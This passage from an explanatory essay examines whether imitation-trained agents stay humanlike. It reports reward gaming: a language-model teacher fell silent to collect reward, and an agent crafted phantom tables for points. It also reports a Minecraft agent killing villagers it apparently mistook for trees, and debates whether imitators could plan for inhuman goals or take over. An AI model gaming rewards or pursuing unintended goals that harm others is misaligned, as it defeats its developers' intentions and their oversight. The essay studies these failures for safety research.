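The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that p(a) is what people really do. Developers have only a trained copy, which may be wrong. The driving policy in the opening section, for example, gave a 1% chance to swerving into oncoming traffic, when the true human rate was zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 built on that copy could swerve every time if swerving earned the most reward, because it can make an action up to 100 times as likely as the copy does, and 100 times 1% is 100%.

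A KL penalty has the same weakness because it keeps the agent close to the copy, which can itself differ from people. An agent that swerves as often as the copy gets no penalty for swerving, even if people swerve at a different rate.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem, mentioned in the opening section, shows that even an ideal copy has this problem in new situations. The proof takes any program that predicts people well and adds an instruction that if event E ever happens, the program should stop predicting people and do whatever earns the most reward. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so we can't tell them apart however much data we have.

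The altered program has less weight than the original only because it is longer. The ideal learner in the theorem gives every possible program an initial weight, which halves for each extra bit of length. If the new instruction takes Δ bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. An agent that waits for E and then follows the altered program incurs a total KL penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

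If the instruction took 100 bits, for instance, the total would be about 69 in the natural-log units used so far, or less than 0.006 per action over a ten-minute Minecraft game of 12,000 actions. The theorem also uses the stricter order of the divergence, with the trained policy first, so changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

An agent can switch to a different behavior and incur little penalty for it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The same base model played the student and served as the human copy, and each conversation had a fixed KL budget, which limited how far the teacher could diverge from the copy. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, which the scoring program rated as neutral, for half the maximum reward.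 The teacher incurred most of the penalty in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little.

With a budget of 10, the teacher also fell silent often, though less reliably. For a quantilizer, a divergence of 10 means choosing from the best 1 in 22,000 human conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the model that imitates them.

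A second language model compared conversations from the original model and the budget-20 teacher. It rated the original better 89% of the time and more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time. The trained teacher had become less humanlike and easier to predict once someone had watched a few turns.

### Which assumptions hold up

The theorem needs a copy that leaves some room for inhuman acts in unfamiliar situations. Chess gives a small test of this. Lichess rejects illegal moves, so its records contain none. In positions from real games, Allie's first choice was legal 100.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on games made of random moves, which look nothing like human play. When the king was in check in those games, its first choice was illegal 3.4% of the time. So the copy occasionally favored illegal moves, which its training data never contained.

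Agents seem to lose less of their humanlike behavior when situations are only mildly unfamiliar. In *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish, and a random draw decided whose suggestion to play each turn. This could lead Maia into positions that people seldom reach. Its suggestions still showed most of the human biases examined, although it didn't avoid moving pieces backward any more than Leela did.

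Another assumption of the theorem is that earning nearly the maximum reward is bad. In Go, earning the maximum reward means winning, so the assumption doesn't hold and AlphaGo's success doesn't count against the theorem. The assumption is easier to believe in Minecraft, where the agent could earn points for crafting tables that didn't exist.

The theorem also doesn't show that every KL limit fails. It gives an amount of KL divergence that is enough for the agent to misbehave, and a tighter limit may still hold. A budget of 10 nats is only about 14 bits, which seems far too short for instructions to search for the most rewarding behavior, so the theorem alone would not have predicted trouble in the experiment. The silent teacher could stay within that budget because saying nothing is so simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm one step of their argument, that highly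 rewarded behavior is simple because it is highly rewarded.

The theorem's ideal learner can't run on any real computer, and neural networks may leave more or less room for inhuman acts than it does. Cohen and colleagues argue that if even perfectly careful reasoning has this flaw, we should be wary of the same flaw in systems that get closer to such reasoning.

One proposed remedy is a more cautious copy of the person. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.2% and zero, the copy gives it zero. Where the models disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the copy asks a human for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the copy never makes an action more likely than people do, so a KL penalty or a quantilizer built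 on it would again limit how far the agent can depart from people themselves.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version that keeps this guarantee. Like DAgger, it also needs a person available to answer its questions, especially early on.

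## Villagers mistaken for trees, and whether humanlike behavior implies humanlike goals

In 2024, researchers put OpenAI's Minecraft agent in a situation that recordings of human play are very unlikely to include. They held a villager still under the leaves of a tree. Villagers are computer-controlled characters who live in villages and trade with players. The agent punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes.

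### The experiment

*Interpretability in Action* starts from a known weakness of vision models, which often recognize an object partly by what usually surrounds it. The researchers suspected that the agent might take something brown under green leaves for a tree trunk. They compare this to male jewel beetles in Australia, which mistake brown beer bottles for females.

The researchers first tried villagers standing under leaves in ordinary villages. The agent sometimes attacked them, but they quickly ran away and it stopped attacking. So the researchers put four invisible barrier blocks around a villager in brown clothes, with leaves and logs overhead. The barriers kept the villager from fleeing and limited how close the agent could get. Killing the villager took about 20 punches.

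In another version, the agent could choose between two such villagers, one to the left and one to the right. Over about 100 runs, it went for each roughly half the time. In several runs it ignored both and ran to real trees farther away, and once it turned around and left.

These tests used the reward-trained agent, which had earned points for logs. Punching a villager earned nothing, so this wasn't reward hacking like the phantom crafting tables. But the researchers studied only this version, so we can't tell whether the mistake came from copying people or from the reward training. Running the same scene with the pretrained policy, the early-game policy and the reward-trained agent would help settle that. An episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so 300 episodes for each of the three would take about 225 hours of processor time.

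The agent might also have learned to attack villagers from players who do so on purpose. But it stopped going after villagers when they ran away, and a player who wanted a villager dead would probably keep chasing it. A stronger test would be to hold a villager still in an open field with no leaves nearby.

### A wrong category or a wrong goal

The experiment shows that the agent classifies objects differently from people. A Minecraft player can recognize a villager under a tree, but leaves above a still brown shape were often enough to make the agent start chopping. When the researchers mapped which parts of the picture most affected the agent, they found that from a distance it seemed to rely more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk. That works well in ordinary play, where the brown thing under the leaves is nearly always wood.

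Still, the network had picked up some difference between the villager and a tree. In front of a real tree, the agent often gave attacking a probability above 99.99%. In a preliminary test, the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99%, and the agent left the villager alone. But the rule also stopped it from finishing its task. It chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, then got stuck trying to dig down through grass.

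*Interpretability in Action* calls the attack a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent's skills stop working. In their best-known example, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent skillfully avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

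The villager case is harder to classify because we can't tell from the punches alone whether the agent's vision or its goal was wrong. The agent may have been seeking wood, as intended, and mistaken a villager for a trunk. Or it may have seen accurately but been seeking brown things under leaves.

One recorded episode seems to favor the first reading, but a habit could also explain it. The agent punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs above, as a person might after noticing the mistake. Chopping a log also takes three seconds (60 attack actions), so an agent that habitually hits for three seconds and then looks up for the next log would have done the same.

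This is like the car that slows for the painted stripes of a crosswalk. An agent that recognizes villagers and an agent that merely sees no tree will both leave alone a villager standing in a field, so we can distinguish them only by testing them in an unusual scene.

### 140 agents trained almost the same way

The researchers compare their work to a behavioral biology lab with a single rat, but they also briefly tried a second agent, STEVE-1, and easily got it to chop up village houses. This may be a different kind of mistake from confusing villagers with trees, because village houses often contain real wood. An agent could identify the wood correctly and still not understand that the house is somebody's home.

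In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) had made that agent by training VPT to follow short instructions. They used behavior cloning on about 750 hours of play, 72% from OpenAI's contractors and the rest from VPT agents. Few of the recordings came with instructions, so the researchers picked a later moment in each one and treated what the screen showed then as the player's goal. The agent learned to predict the player's actions given that goal.

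The agent often ignored its instructions and fell back on its old behavior. Lifshitz and colleagues dealt with this by exaggerating the effect of the instruction. They computed the network's scores for each action with and without the instruction, and combined them as

(1 + λ) × score with instruction − λ × score without it.

If λ is 3 and an instruction makes an action twice as likely, the formula makes it 16 times as likely before rescaling. The agent then follows instructions much better, but it no longer takes each action at the same rate as the humans in the recordings.

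*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) repeats this training to produce 140 agents with the same settings, varying only controlled sources of randomness, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the data. The agents have similar skill on familiar tasks, but in one setting with villagers, one agent killed them less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. Over ten such encounters, an agent with a 5% kill rate would kill no villagers about 60% of the time, while one with a 50% kill rate would kill none about once in 1,000 times.

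How convincing this gap is depends on how many episodes each agent played, because the highest and lowest rates among 140 agents can be far apart by chance even if the agents are identical. Suppose every agent had a 25% chance of killing villagers in any given episode. With 20 episodes each, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one agent killed none. With 100 episodes each, a rate below 5% would almost never occur by luck.

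Another result from the same study doesn't depend on picking extremes. Some training runs differed only in the last binary digit of a single starting weight, which changes the weight by about one part in ten million in the usual 32-bit format. The resulting agents acted nearly as differently from one another as agents whose starting weights and data order were all random.

This makes the agents harder to predict, even though most of their training data came from humans. If two agents learned from the same recordings, the recordings can't explain why they differ. Someone who knew Minecraft players well, had watched every hour of the training video and had tested one agent could still be badly wrong about another. A developer who retrains an agent, even with the same data and settings, would have to test it again.

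Some human players are also much rougher with villagers than others, but we can often learn something about how a person will behave in a strange situation from how they behave in ordinary ones. These agents were about equally capable on ordinary tasks, so their scores on those tasks were little help in predicting which one would kill more villagers.

The variation could also be useful. A rough version of the cautious copy from the previous section could use a handful of the 140 agents and attack only when all of them strongly favor attacking. An agent that rarely kills villagers would then keep the group from attacking them. The 99% rule suggests that this might also block harmless actions, since the agents may disagree about things like how to dig through grass.

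### Many goals fit the same behavior

Watching an agent for longer won't necessarily reveal its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this even for an observer who knows what someone would do in every possible situation.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair explains the person's policy π if

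p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is one line long, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Applied to the agent under the tree, at least five explanations fit everything it does.

| What the agent is after | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Wood | Fairly sensibly, but it sometimes mistakes a villager for a trunk |
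| Nothing | It repeats fixed habits |
| Doing exactly what it does at each moment | It picks the best action right now |
| Not doing what it does at each moment | It picks the worst action right now |
| Having as little wood as possible | It works against its own aim, with occasional lapses |

Most people would choose the first explanation and call the others silly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't justify this choice. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that explains the behavior must contain enough information to produce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior alone. "Nothing, just habits" needs little more than that description. The explanation in the last row is the first one with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly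 as long.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions count as mistakes and how bad each mistake is. This is the weakest part of the paper, and they label it a conjecture. The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. But even if the sensible explanation were as short as the others, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

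The theorem still leaves room for prediction, because all five explanations describe the same policy and so lead to the same predictions. An imitator can also copy people without working out why they act as they do. Predictions become less reliable when an observer has seen only some of the behavior and fills in the rest by guessing at goals. For example, an observer might infer that a player who wants wood will leave villagers alone. That is a good inference about a human player, but it could be wrong about an agent that mistakes villagers for trees.

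According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can infer one another's goals because they share assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make, and behavior alone can't supply those assumptions. An observer of a humanlike agent is likely to make the same assumptions without checking that they apply. The method behind STEVE-1 assumes, much more crudely, that whatever a player ended up doing was the goal, so a player who falls into lava becomes an example of how to reach lava. This is fine for teaching an agent which actions lead to which outcomes, but it would be a poor way to find out what players want.

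### Whether an imitator might plan for its own ends

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* goes further and suggests that a model could copy human behavior well and still contain a planner with goals no human has. Krueger's argument has three steps.

1. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that favors simple explanations should learn something close to human planning.
2. It won't learn exactly the same process.
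3. The planning it does learn might therefore serve other ends, and a planner with other ends could be dangerous.

This could happen if the model learns to plan but doesn't learn the limits on what people want. Suppose that players who need a shelter gather 20 logs and then stop. If every recording ended at 15 logs, "gather 20 logs" and "gather as many logs as possible" would fit the recordings equally well, and the second goal is simpler. The two goals would lead to different behavior only in games long enough to gather more than 20 logs.

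The third step is the weakest, since a copy can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. Krueger admits this, and also notes that people often know things about their situation that the model can't see, which could make the model's solution look very different. Developers could also choose models that are bad at planning. Krueger ends the post very uncertain about how much the problem matters.

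Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all of its data, which answers this example because recordings of players who stop at 20 logs would rule out the model that never stops. A model that acted like a person in most situations and planned perfectly in a few special ones would be a strangely complicated explanation of the recordings. They also point out that, on Krueger's view, planning without limits would mean taking control of everything that might interfere, which is easy to distinguish from even very careful human work.

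They then consider whether a model might settle on a wrong explanation that is very close to the right one. They argue that an advanced learner would probably make the small correction, because training rewards an explanation for fitting the data, not for being close to one that does.

In the villager experiment, the agent behaved as if it had learned something like "chop brown things under leaves" rather than "chop tree trunks." The two rules are similar, and training corrects such a mistake only if the data include cases where they call for different actions. Villagers standing still under leaves must be very rare in the recordings, so the mistake can remain after training.

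This supports Krueger only weakly, though. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about pure imitators that are far more advanced than this agent, which was also trained for reward. Mistaking a villager for a tree doesn't require a long-term plan either, and the agent's memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, which would make it hard to carry out a secret long-term plan.

### Predicting people without being like them

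Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that even a model that copies people perfectly may work nothing like a person inside. His argument doesn't assume that the model has any plan. Its premises are about language models.

1. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, not for writing as they do.
2. Predicting can take more ability than writing. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and post the product followed by the primes, but a model that has read only the product must factor it to predict what comes next.
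3. So the model's task is different from being a person, and harder.
4. It would therefore be surprising if the model ended up thinking as people do.

The second premise is sound, but the fourth step doesn't follow from it. A reviewer on LessWrong pointed out that whether the model thinks differently depends on whether its task is different, not on whether it is harder. Others noted that we can't infer from the hardest parts of a task how a particular model of limited size will do the rest. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people also learn partly by predicting what they will see and hear next, and nobody concludes that people are only predictors.

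There is some direct evidence that the Minecraft agent's behavior can resemble a player's but have different causes. When the agent copies the break a player takes to fetch a glass of water, it stops only because it has some probability of pressing nothing. The agent can also sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes it three to ten minutes, despite its short memory. The researchers who studied it compare it to Clive Wearing, a musician with severe amnesia who remembered only about the last seven seconds but could still play long piano pieces.

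They found that the agent always attends to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as the moment when it finished a stone pickaxe. They suspect the agent uses these older frames to work out which stage of the task it has reached. When they erased its memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log and couldn't craft anything. They conclude that it has probably learned to play differently from people.

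Cohen and Hutter answer a related argument that they trace to Yudkowsky. The argument is that if a model can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, it must be able to do that reasoning itself, and the part that does this reasoning might use it to gain control over people. They reply that such a part needs to receive a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do. When the model imitates a player who needs wood, this part would receive the player's goal and options. Even if it worked out a dangerous plan for some other goal, nothing would make the model carry the plan out.

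That reply is strongest for a model trained only to imitate. Reward training changes an agent's actions based on their results, so the agent could come to use the same planning ability to pursue a different goal. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider agents trained with rewards much more dangerous.

### How humanlike a safe agent has to be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) asks whether an AI with strange motives could still be safe. The essay responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith summarizes the book's argument roughly as follows.

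1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives.
2. The world that such an AI would like best is one that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.
4. So building a superintelligent AI by these methods would lead to disaster.

Carlsmith doubts the first premise, because models that learn from human material pick up human concepts such as honesty early on, and those concepts may shape their goals. But the main objection is that we only need AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, rather than AIs that pursue some ideal world as hard as they can. An AI could reliably refuse those actions for reasons that no person would have.

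Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. Small changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person can fool a classifier, so classifiers evidently don't see as people do. They are still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those they trained on. Similarly, a safe AI needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually encounters, not in every situation anyone could invent.

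The villager experiment partly supports this. In ordinary villages, mistaking villagers for trees led to less harm because the villagers ran away and the agent stopped pursuing them. A death occurred in 30% of episodes only when there were invisible barriers.

But the experiment also shows that the argument is weakest when an agent misreads a situation, because an agent can't refuse an action it doesn't recognize. Even a firm rule against attacking villagers wouldn't stop an agent that mistook a villager for a tree. Testing makes the problem harder to catch, because the 140 agents' good behavior in familiar situations didn't show how each would behave in this one. Someone would have to know in advance which unusual situations matter and test for them.

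Carlsmith accepts part of this. He says that strange motives make it harder for people to predict how an AI will act in a given case, and he calls relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people extremely dangerous. He argues that an agent can be safe without being humanlike, but doesn't claim that people could easily anticipate what such an agent would do.

### Telling copied habits from copied goals

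An agent that has copied a human habit does what people do in the same situation. If it has also copied the goal behind the habit, it should find a new way to get the same result when the usual way stops working. The difference shows only in situations where the habit and the goal lead to different actions.

*Interpretability in Action* includes two small tests of this kind. In one, the researchers placed the agent, equipped with an iron pickaxe, in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond earned about 20 times as much reward as a log, but the agent normally starts by chopping trees. It chose the tree on the first try and the diamond on the second, so the test is inconclusive without many more runs.

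In the other test, they gave the agent enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. In the first episode, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went off to chop trees, which looks like habit. But they ran more than 500 more episodes before it did this again. In most of those episodes, it used the logs and carried on with the task. This fits a goal better than a fixed routine of chopping first. But human players who have logs also craft with them, so a habit could explain it too.

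Researchers could get clearer results by changing how things look. They could make logs look like some unfamiliar block and wait for the agent to break one by accident, which would put a log in its inventory. If the agent is after wood, it should then break more of these blocks, but if it only has a habit of chopping things that look like trees, it should walk away. Researchers could also make ordinary trees yield nothing. Breaking a log takes three seconds, so two failures would fit within the agent's memory, and an agent that wants wood should start to look elsewhere. An agent that wants wood could still fail either test if it learns too poorly to notice the change.

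Researchers could look inside the network to tell whether an agent attacks villagers because of bad vision or a bad goal. They would find one pattern of activity that appears when the agent faces a tree and another that appears when it faces a villager in the open. If a villager under leaves produces only the tree pattern, the agent probably mistook it for a tree. If both patterns appear and the agent attacks anyway, better vision wouldn't fix the problem. Repeating this on the 140 agents would show whether those that kill the most villagers are also the worst at recognizing them. *MultiSTEVE-1s* reports that several known parts of VPT's attention system kept their roles after the new training, so some of the same measurements should work across agents.

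An agent may leave villagers alone only because the players it copied usually did, so concern for others needs a different test. Suppose a villager is standing on a log above a pit of lava, and taking the log would drop the villager in. Few players have faced this, so the agent has hardly any habit to copy. A player who cared about the villager would take wood from somewhere else. The researchers would first have to check that the agent recognizes the villager and won't remove a block from under its own feet in the same position. If it passes both checks and still takes the log, it has learned to avoid lava itself but not to care whether others fall in.

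## Cheating and griefing in gameplay recordings

The agent that killed villagers under trees probably made a mistake that few players make. An agent can also learn harmful behavior directly from recordings of people who cheat or grief. This is the "inappropriate behavior" that Baker and colleagues warned about.

The data filter did little to keep out griefing. It checked only for survival mode and an uncluttered picture, so a clear recording of someone burning down another player's house would have passed. Leaving out multiplayer videos probably removed much of the griefing by accident, since griefing involves harming other players.

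### Taking from villages that nobody owns

The Minecraft agent raided villages more often after its house-building training, though Baker and colleagues don't report by how much.

Taking items from a village chest in a single-player world isn't misconduct. The game creates the villages and fills their chests with items for players to find, and no other person loses anything. On a shared server, the same keypresses in a house that another player built would be theft. The agent might not be able to tell the two situations apart, because both show a chest in a house and it had seen little multiplayer play.

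So an agent could learn to steal even if its training recordings contain no theft, and removing misconduct from the data wouldn't help. Adding ordinary multiplayer recordings might help, since most players leave other people's chests alone, but it would also add examples of griefing.

Whether betrayal is acceptable depends on the setting in the same way. In Diplomacy, turning on an ally is part of the game. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes cleaning records of human games by removing nonstandard maps, unusual rules and games with fewer than seven players. Removing the betrayals as well would have made an agent trained to imitate those games worse at Diplomacy. But an agent that turned on its allies in a cooperative building game would be a bad teammate.

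Speedrunners, who probably made some of NitroGen's training videos, often exploit faults in a game to skip parts of it. Many speedrunning contests allow this, but an agent that copies speedrunners could do the same in a match where other players consider it cheating.

### How common cheating is

Most published cheating rates measure the share of matches affected. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) report for June estimates that 5.5% to 6.6% of matches in the online shooting game had at least one suspected cheater. The company's figure for the game's launch week was about 2%, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Only 2% of Battlefield 6 matches during launch week*. In August 2026 the rate fell from 4.64% to 2.89% and then rose to 3.24%, as Kicevski reports in *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (2026).

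Comparisons between months are uncertain because EA revises its figures as evidence comes in. For example, it lowered its estimate for December 31 from 3.09% to 2.28% a month later. *『BF6』シーズン4アンチチート強化、TPM 2.0の厳格化を再開* (taiga, 2026) reports that EA was also changing its method in late August. Tech Edition's *How Riot Games is tackling the rise of video game cheaters* reports that the developer's figure for ranked matches in Valorant, another shooting game, was under 1% for early 2025.

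An imitator learns from individual players, so the share of players who cheat matters more than the share of matches with a cheater. Battlefield's largest matches have 64 players. If every match were that size, cheaters were spread at random, and 6% of matches had at least one cheater, only about one player recording in 1,000 would come from a cheater.

The share can be much higher in other games. In *AntiCheatPT*, Loo, Lužkov and Burelli (2025) checked a sample of Counter-Strike 2 matches in which no player had a ban for cheating. About 2.8% of the players they had labeled honest turned out to be cheating. Players had shared the matches on a website, so the matches may not be typical. Comparable figures for griefing are hard to find.

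### Recording whoever is winning

How researchers choose players to record can also change the share of cheaters in the data. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent on 95 hours of play from public servers. To collect skilled play, they joined as spectators and used a script that followed whoever had the best score. They removed periods when the player stood still. They mention the game's "widespread cheating problem" as a reason automated control is difficult, but don't describe any step for removing cheaters.

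Suppose that 2% of players use software that aims for them, and that a cheater leads any match that includes one. In a match of 20 people, the chance of at least one cheater is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A script that records the leading player would then spend about a third of its time recording cheaters.

Cheaters don't seem to make up as much as a third of the recordings. The recordings contain 26,516 kills and 16,324 deaths, or about 1.6 kills per death, while a strong player whom Pearce and Zhu tested against other people had a ratio of 2.3. If a third of the recordings showed players who almost never missed, the ratio would probably be higher. Pearce and Zhu also suspected that the game matched players partly by how trustworthy their accounts seemed, which could have kept some cheaters away.

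An agent that learns from a cheater won't necessarily cheat in the same way. If software turns the player's aim onto a visible enemy, the agent can learn the same movement because it sees the enemy too. But some cheats show the player enemies behind walls, and a spectator's recording wouldn't include that display. The recording would show the player aiming at a blank wall just before an enemy appears. The agent might learn to aim at walls occasionally for no visible reason.

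The Counter-Strike agent showed no sign of superhuman aim. Before further training, it made 0.68 kills a minute against people, compared with 4.27 for the strong player. It did learn some mischief, such as shooting at chickens.

Pearce and Zhu then trained the agent on about three hours of play by one strong player. They compared where agents and people spent their time on the map, using a distance that is zero when two patterns are identical. The agent's distance from the strong player's pattern fell from 0.53 to 0.35, while its distance from the public players' pattern rose from 0.45 to 0.94. A few hours of chosen examples can override common habits learned from a much larger collection of recordings, but they might not remove rare misconduct, because three hours of good play include few situations in which a griefer would have acted differently.

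### What newer collections leave out

Recent cleaning methods mostly target technical problems, such as the idle play that Magne and colleagues filtered out. *D2E* (2025), which labels YouTube gameplay automatically, even keeps menus and map screens. *ActSWM* (2026), which trains models to predict how a game will unfold, removes unreadable inputs, frames without input and, for some games, the moments after a player dies. None of these steps would filter out a cheater who kept pressing buttons.

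*GameHorizon Suite* (2026), which offers 5,000 hours of play from 21 games, compares gameplay datasets by features such as size, the source of the action labels and whether they include instructions. The comparison has no category for how players behaved.

*X-Ego* (2025) and *EgoCS-400K* (2026) both use recordings of professional Counter-Strike matches, and *EgoCS-400K* has more than 10,000 hours from over 1,000 matches. These collections probably avoid most cheating, because professionals have much more to lose than other players if they are caught. But professionals also play differently from most people, so an ordinary player might find an agent trained on their matches harder to anticipate.

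### Two griefing sessions in every hundred

If 2% of recorded sessions contain griefing, an agent that imitates them faithfully will grief in about 2% of its own sessions, or 20,000 in every million.

The agent griefs in 2% of sessions, the same rate as the people it copied, but its griefing could be harder to avoid. If a small group of people does most of the griefing, a server can ban them, and players can stick with friends who have always behaved well. But every copy of the agent has the same 2% chance of griefing in every session, no matter how many good sessions came before. Someone who plays 50 sessions with it has a 64% chance of seeing it grief at least once.

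An agent with a short memory could spread the griefing across more sessions. Suppose each griefer in the recordings wrecks ten things per session, for an average of 0.2 per session across all players. An agent that remembers only a few seconds can't tell whether it was griefing earlier in the session, so it would scatter these acts over all its sessions. About 18% of its sessions would then contain at least one act of griefing (1 − e^−0.2), even though the total damage would be the same.

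Reward training could also increase the total. If griefing sessions earned 3 points more than other sessions, the exponential rule from the opening section would raise their share from 2% to 29%. No study seems to have counted how often a cloned game agent griefs, so we don't know how close real agents come to any of these figures.

### Removing or labeling bad sessions

Video doesn't come with labels showing which acts were wrong, so a developer who wants to remove them needs another source of labels. Bans are one source, but Loo and colleagues found that they miss most cheaters. In a sample of matches with at least one banned player, 92.6% of the banned players were cheating, but the bans covered only 24.7% of the cheaters. Removing only the banned players' recordings would therefore leave in about three-quarters of the cheaters. Removing all recordings of those matches would remove every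 cheater, but also the honest players.

Loo and colleagues also trained a network to recognize cheating from the four seconds around each kill. It flagged 63% of cheaters' kills and 3.2% of honest players' kills. Cheaters made about 18% of the kills in the test data. If they made only 2%, a filter with the same error rates would remove 4.4% of all kills, and about 70% of those removed would be honest players' kills. Cheaters' share of the remaining kills would fall from 2% to about 0.8%. Judging each player on several kills, as Loo and colleagues recommend, should work better.

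Griefing is harder to label because people disagree about what counts. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) studied more than 10 million reports about 1.46 million players, whom human jurors then judged. It notes that toxic players sometimes don't recognize their own behavior as toxic. It also mentions complaints that Dota 2 players used the game's report system to grief innocent people. A filter based on raw reports could therefore remove a victim's session and keep the griefer's.

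Developers could also keep the bad sessions and label them. The model would receive the label as an extra input during training, and developers would set it to "fair play" whenever the agent runs. The agent could then learn to walk, build and fight from griefers' recordings without copying their griefing. Training on examples of griefing might also help it respond to griefers.

Missed cases are a problem for labeling, as they are for filtering. Any cheating the detector misses gets the "fair play" label, so the agent would still copy it about 0.8% of the time. Labeling also adds a new risk, because anyone who can change the label can turn the agent into a griefer.

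The formula that made STEVE-1 follow instructions more closely might reduce the remaining misconduct, but it would also suppress harmless behavior common among griefers, such as carrying explosives. Published tests of either use of labels on gameplay misconduct are hard to find.

### Training on preferences

Another approach is to let the agent play, compare its attempts and train it toward the better ones. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried this in Bleeding Edge, a combat game for two teams of four. They warn that an agent trained to imitate a varied group of players will copy the "undesirable behaviors of novice or malicious players." Their data covered 9,875 hours of individual play from 8,788 matches. They call it unfiltered, although they left out moments when the player pressed nothing.

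Jelley and colleagues studied route choice rather than misconduct. At the start of a match, players run to one of three jump pads, which launch them toward different parts of the map. People use all three, and the researchers wanted to train an agent that always used the same one.

1. They cloned the full collection of human play. The resulting agent reached a jump pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts, most often the middle one.
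2. They trained it further on 300 successful human runs, 100 to each pad. It then reached a pad 89% of the time and used the three more evenly.
3. They recorded 2,400 of its attempts and used up to 1,000 of them for training. A program compared these in pairs. It preferred the chosen pad to the others, any pad to none, and faster runs to slower ones.
4. They trained a reward model, a network that gives each attempt a score r, to predict these preferences. The predicted chance that attempt A beats attempt B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).
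5. They cloned the 20% of the agent's own training attempts with the highest scores.
6. They trained the agent by trial and error for 9,600 more attempts, about a day of play, with the score as its reward.

By the end, the agent reached the chosen pad nearly every time, whether left or right. The reward model needed only about 100 comparisons to predict more than 90% of preferences correctly. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many in under an hour. They didn't need a KL penalty, probably because they changed only the last part of the network.

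Without the fifth step, the agent learned to go left but reached the right pad only about 40% of the time. Before preference training, only 1% of its successful runs to that pad had started from the points on the right. The agent almost never earned a high score from those points, so it had little to learn from. Preference training would similarly struggle to teach an agent to leave a chest alone if the agent nearly always opens the chest in that situation.

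A reward model can also learn to judge behavior by something that only correlates with it. Jelley and colleagues tried a version that didn't build on the agent's network, and its accuracy for the right-hand pad fell to about 20% as they gave it more comparisons. They suspect that it learned to favor short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad had begun. A reward model for good conduct might similarly penalize every visit to a village if most of the griefing in its training data happened in villages.

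Rare misconduct would take far more comparisons than a choice among three routes. If 2% of sessions contain griefing, only about four in 100 random comparisons would be useful ones that pair a session with griefing and a session without it. If griefing occurs in one session in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 recorded sessions contain none. Developers would then have to set up tempting situations, such as leaving the agent alone with another player's chest.

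Preference training also made the agent less humanlike. People choose a pad partly by where their opponents are, but the trained agent went to the same pad wherever its opponents were. This made the agent easier to predict for anyone who knew what its designers wanted, but a little harder for someone who knew only how people play.

### Whether human misconduct is easier to foresee

Misconduct copied from people is easier to prepare for than misconduct that no person would think of. Players already know that griefers burn houses and steal from chests, and server owners use backups and locked chests to limit the damage. Software that detects human cheaters should also work best on agents that cheat as people do. A developer can watch a sample of the recordings and count the misconduct in them, but this wouldn't have revealed that an agent would collect phantom crafting tables or mistake a villager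 for a tree.

The timing of the misconduct is harder to predict. People who grief often have a reason, such as a grudge or wanting a reaction, and other players may notice insults or threats beforehand. An agent that has copied the acts but not the reasons might give no such warning, and it might wreck a house when nobody is around to react. The threat of a ban may not deter it. It could also copy the ways people avoid getting caught, since cheaters who fear a ban have good reason to look honest. EA's rate includes suspected cheaters whom it may not have enough evidence to punish.

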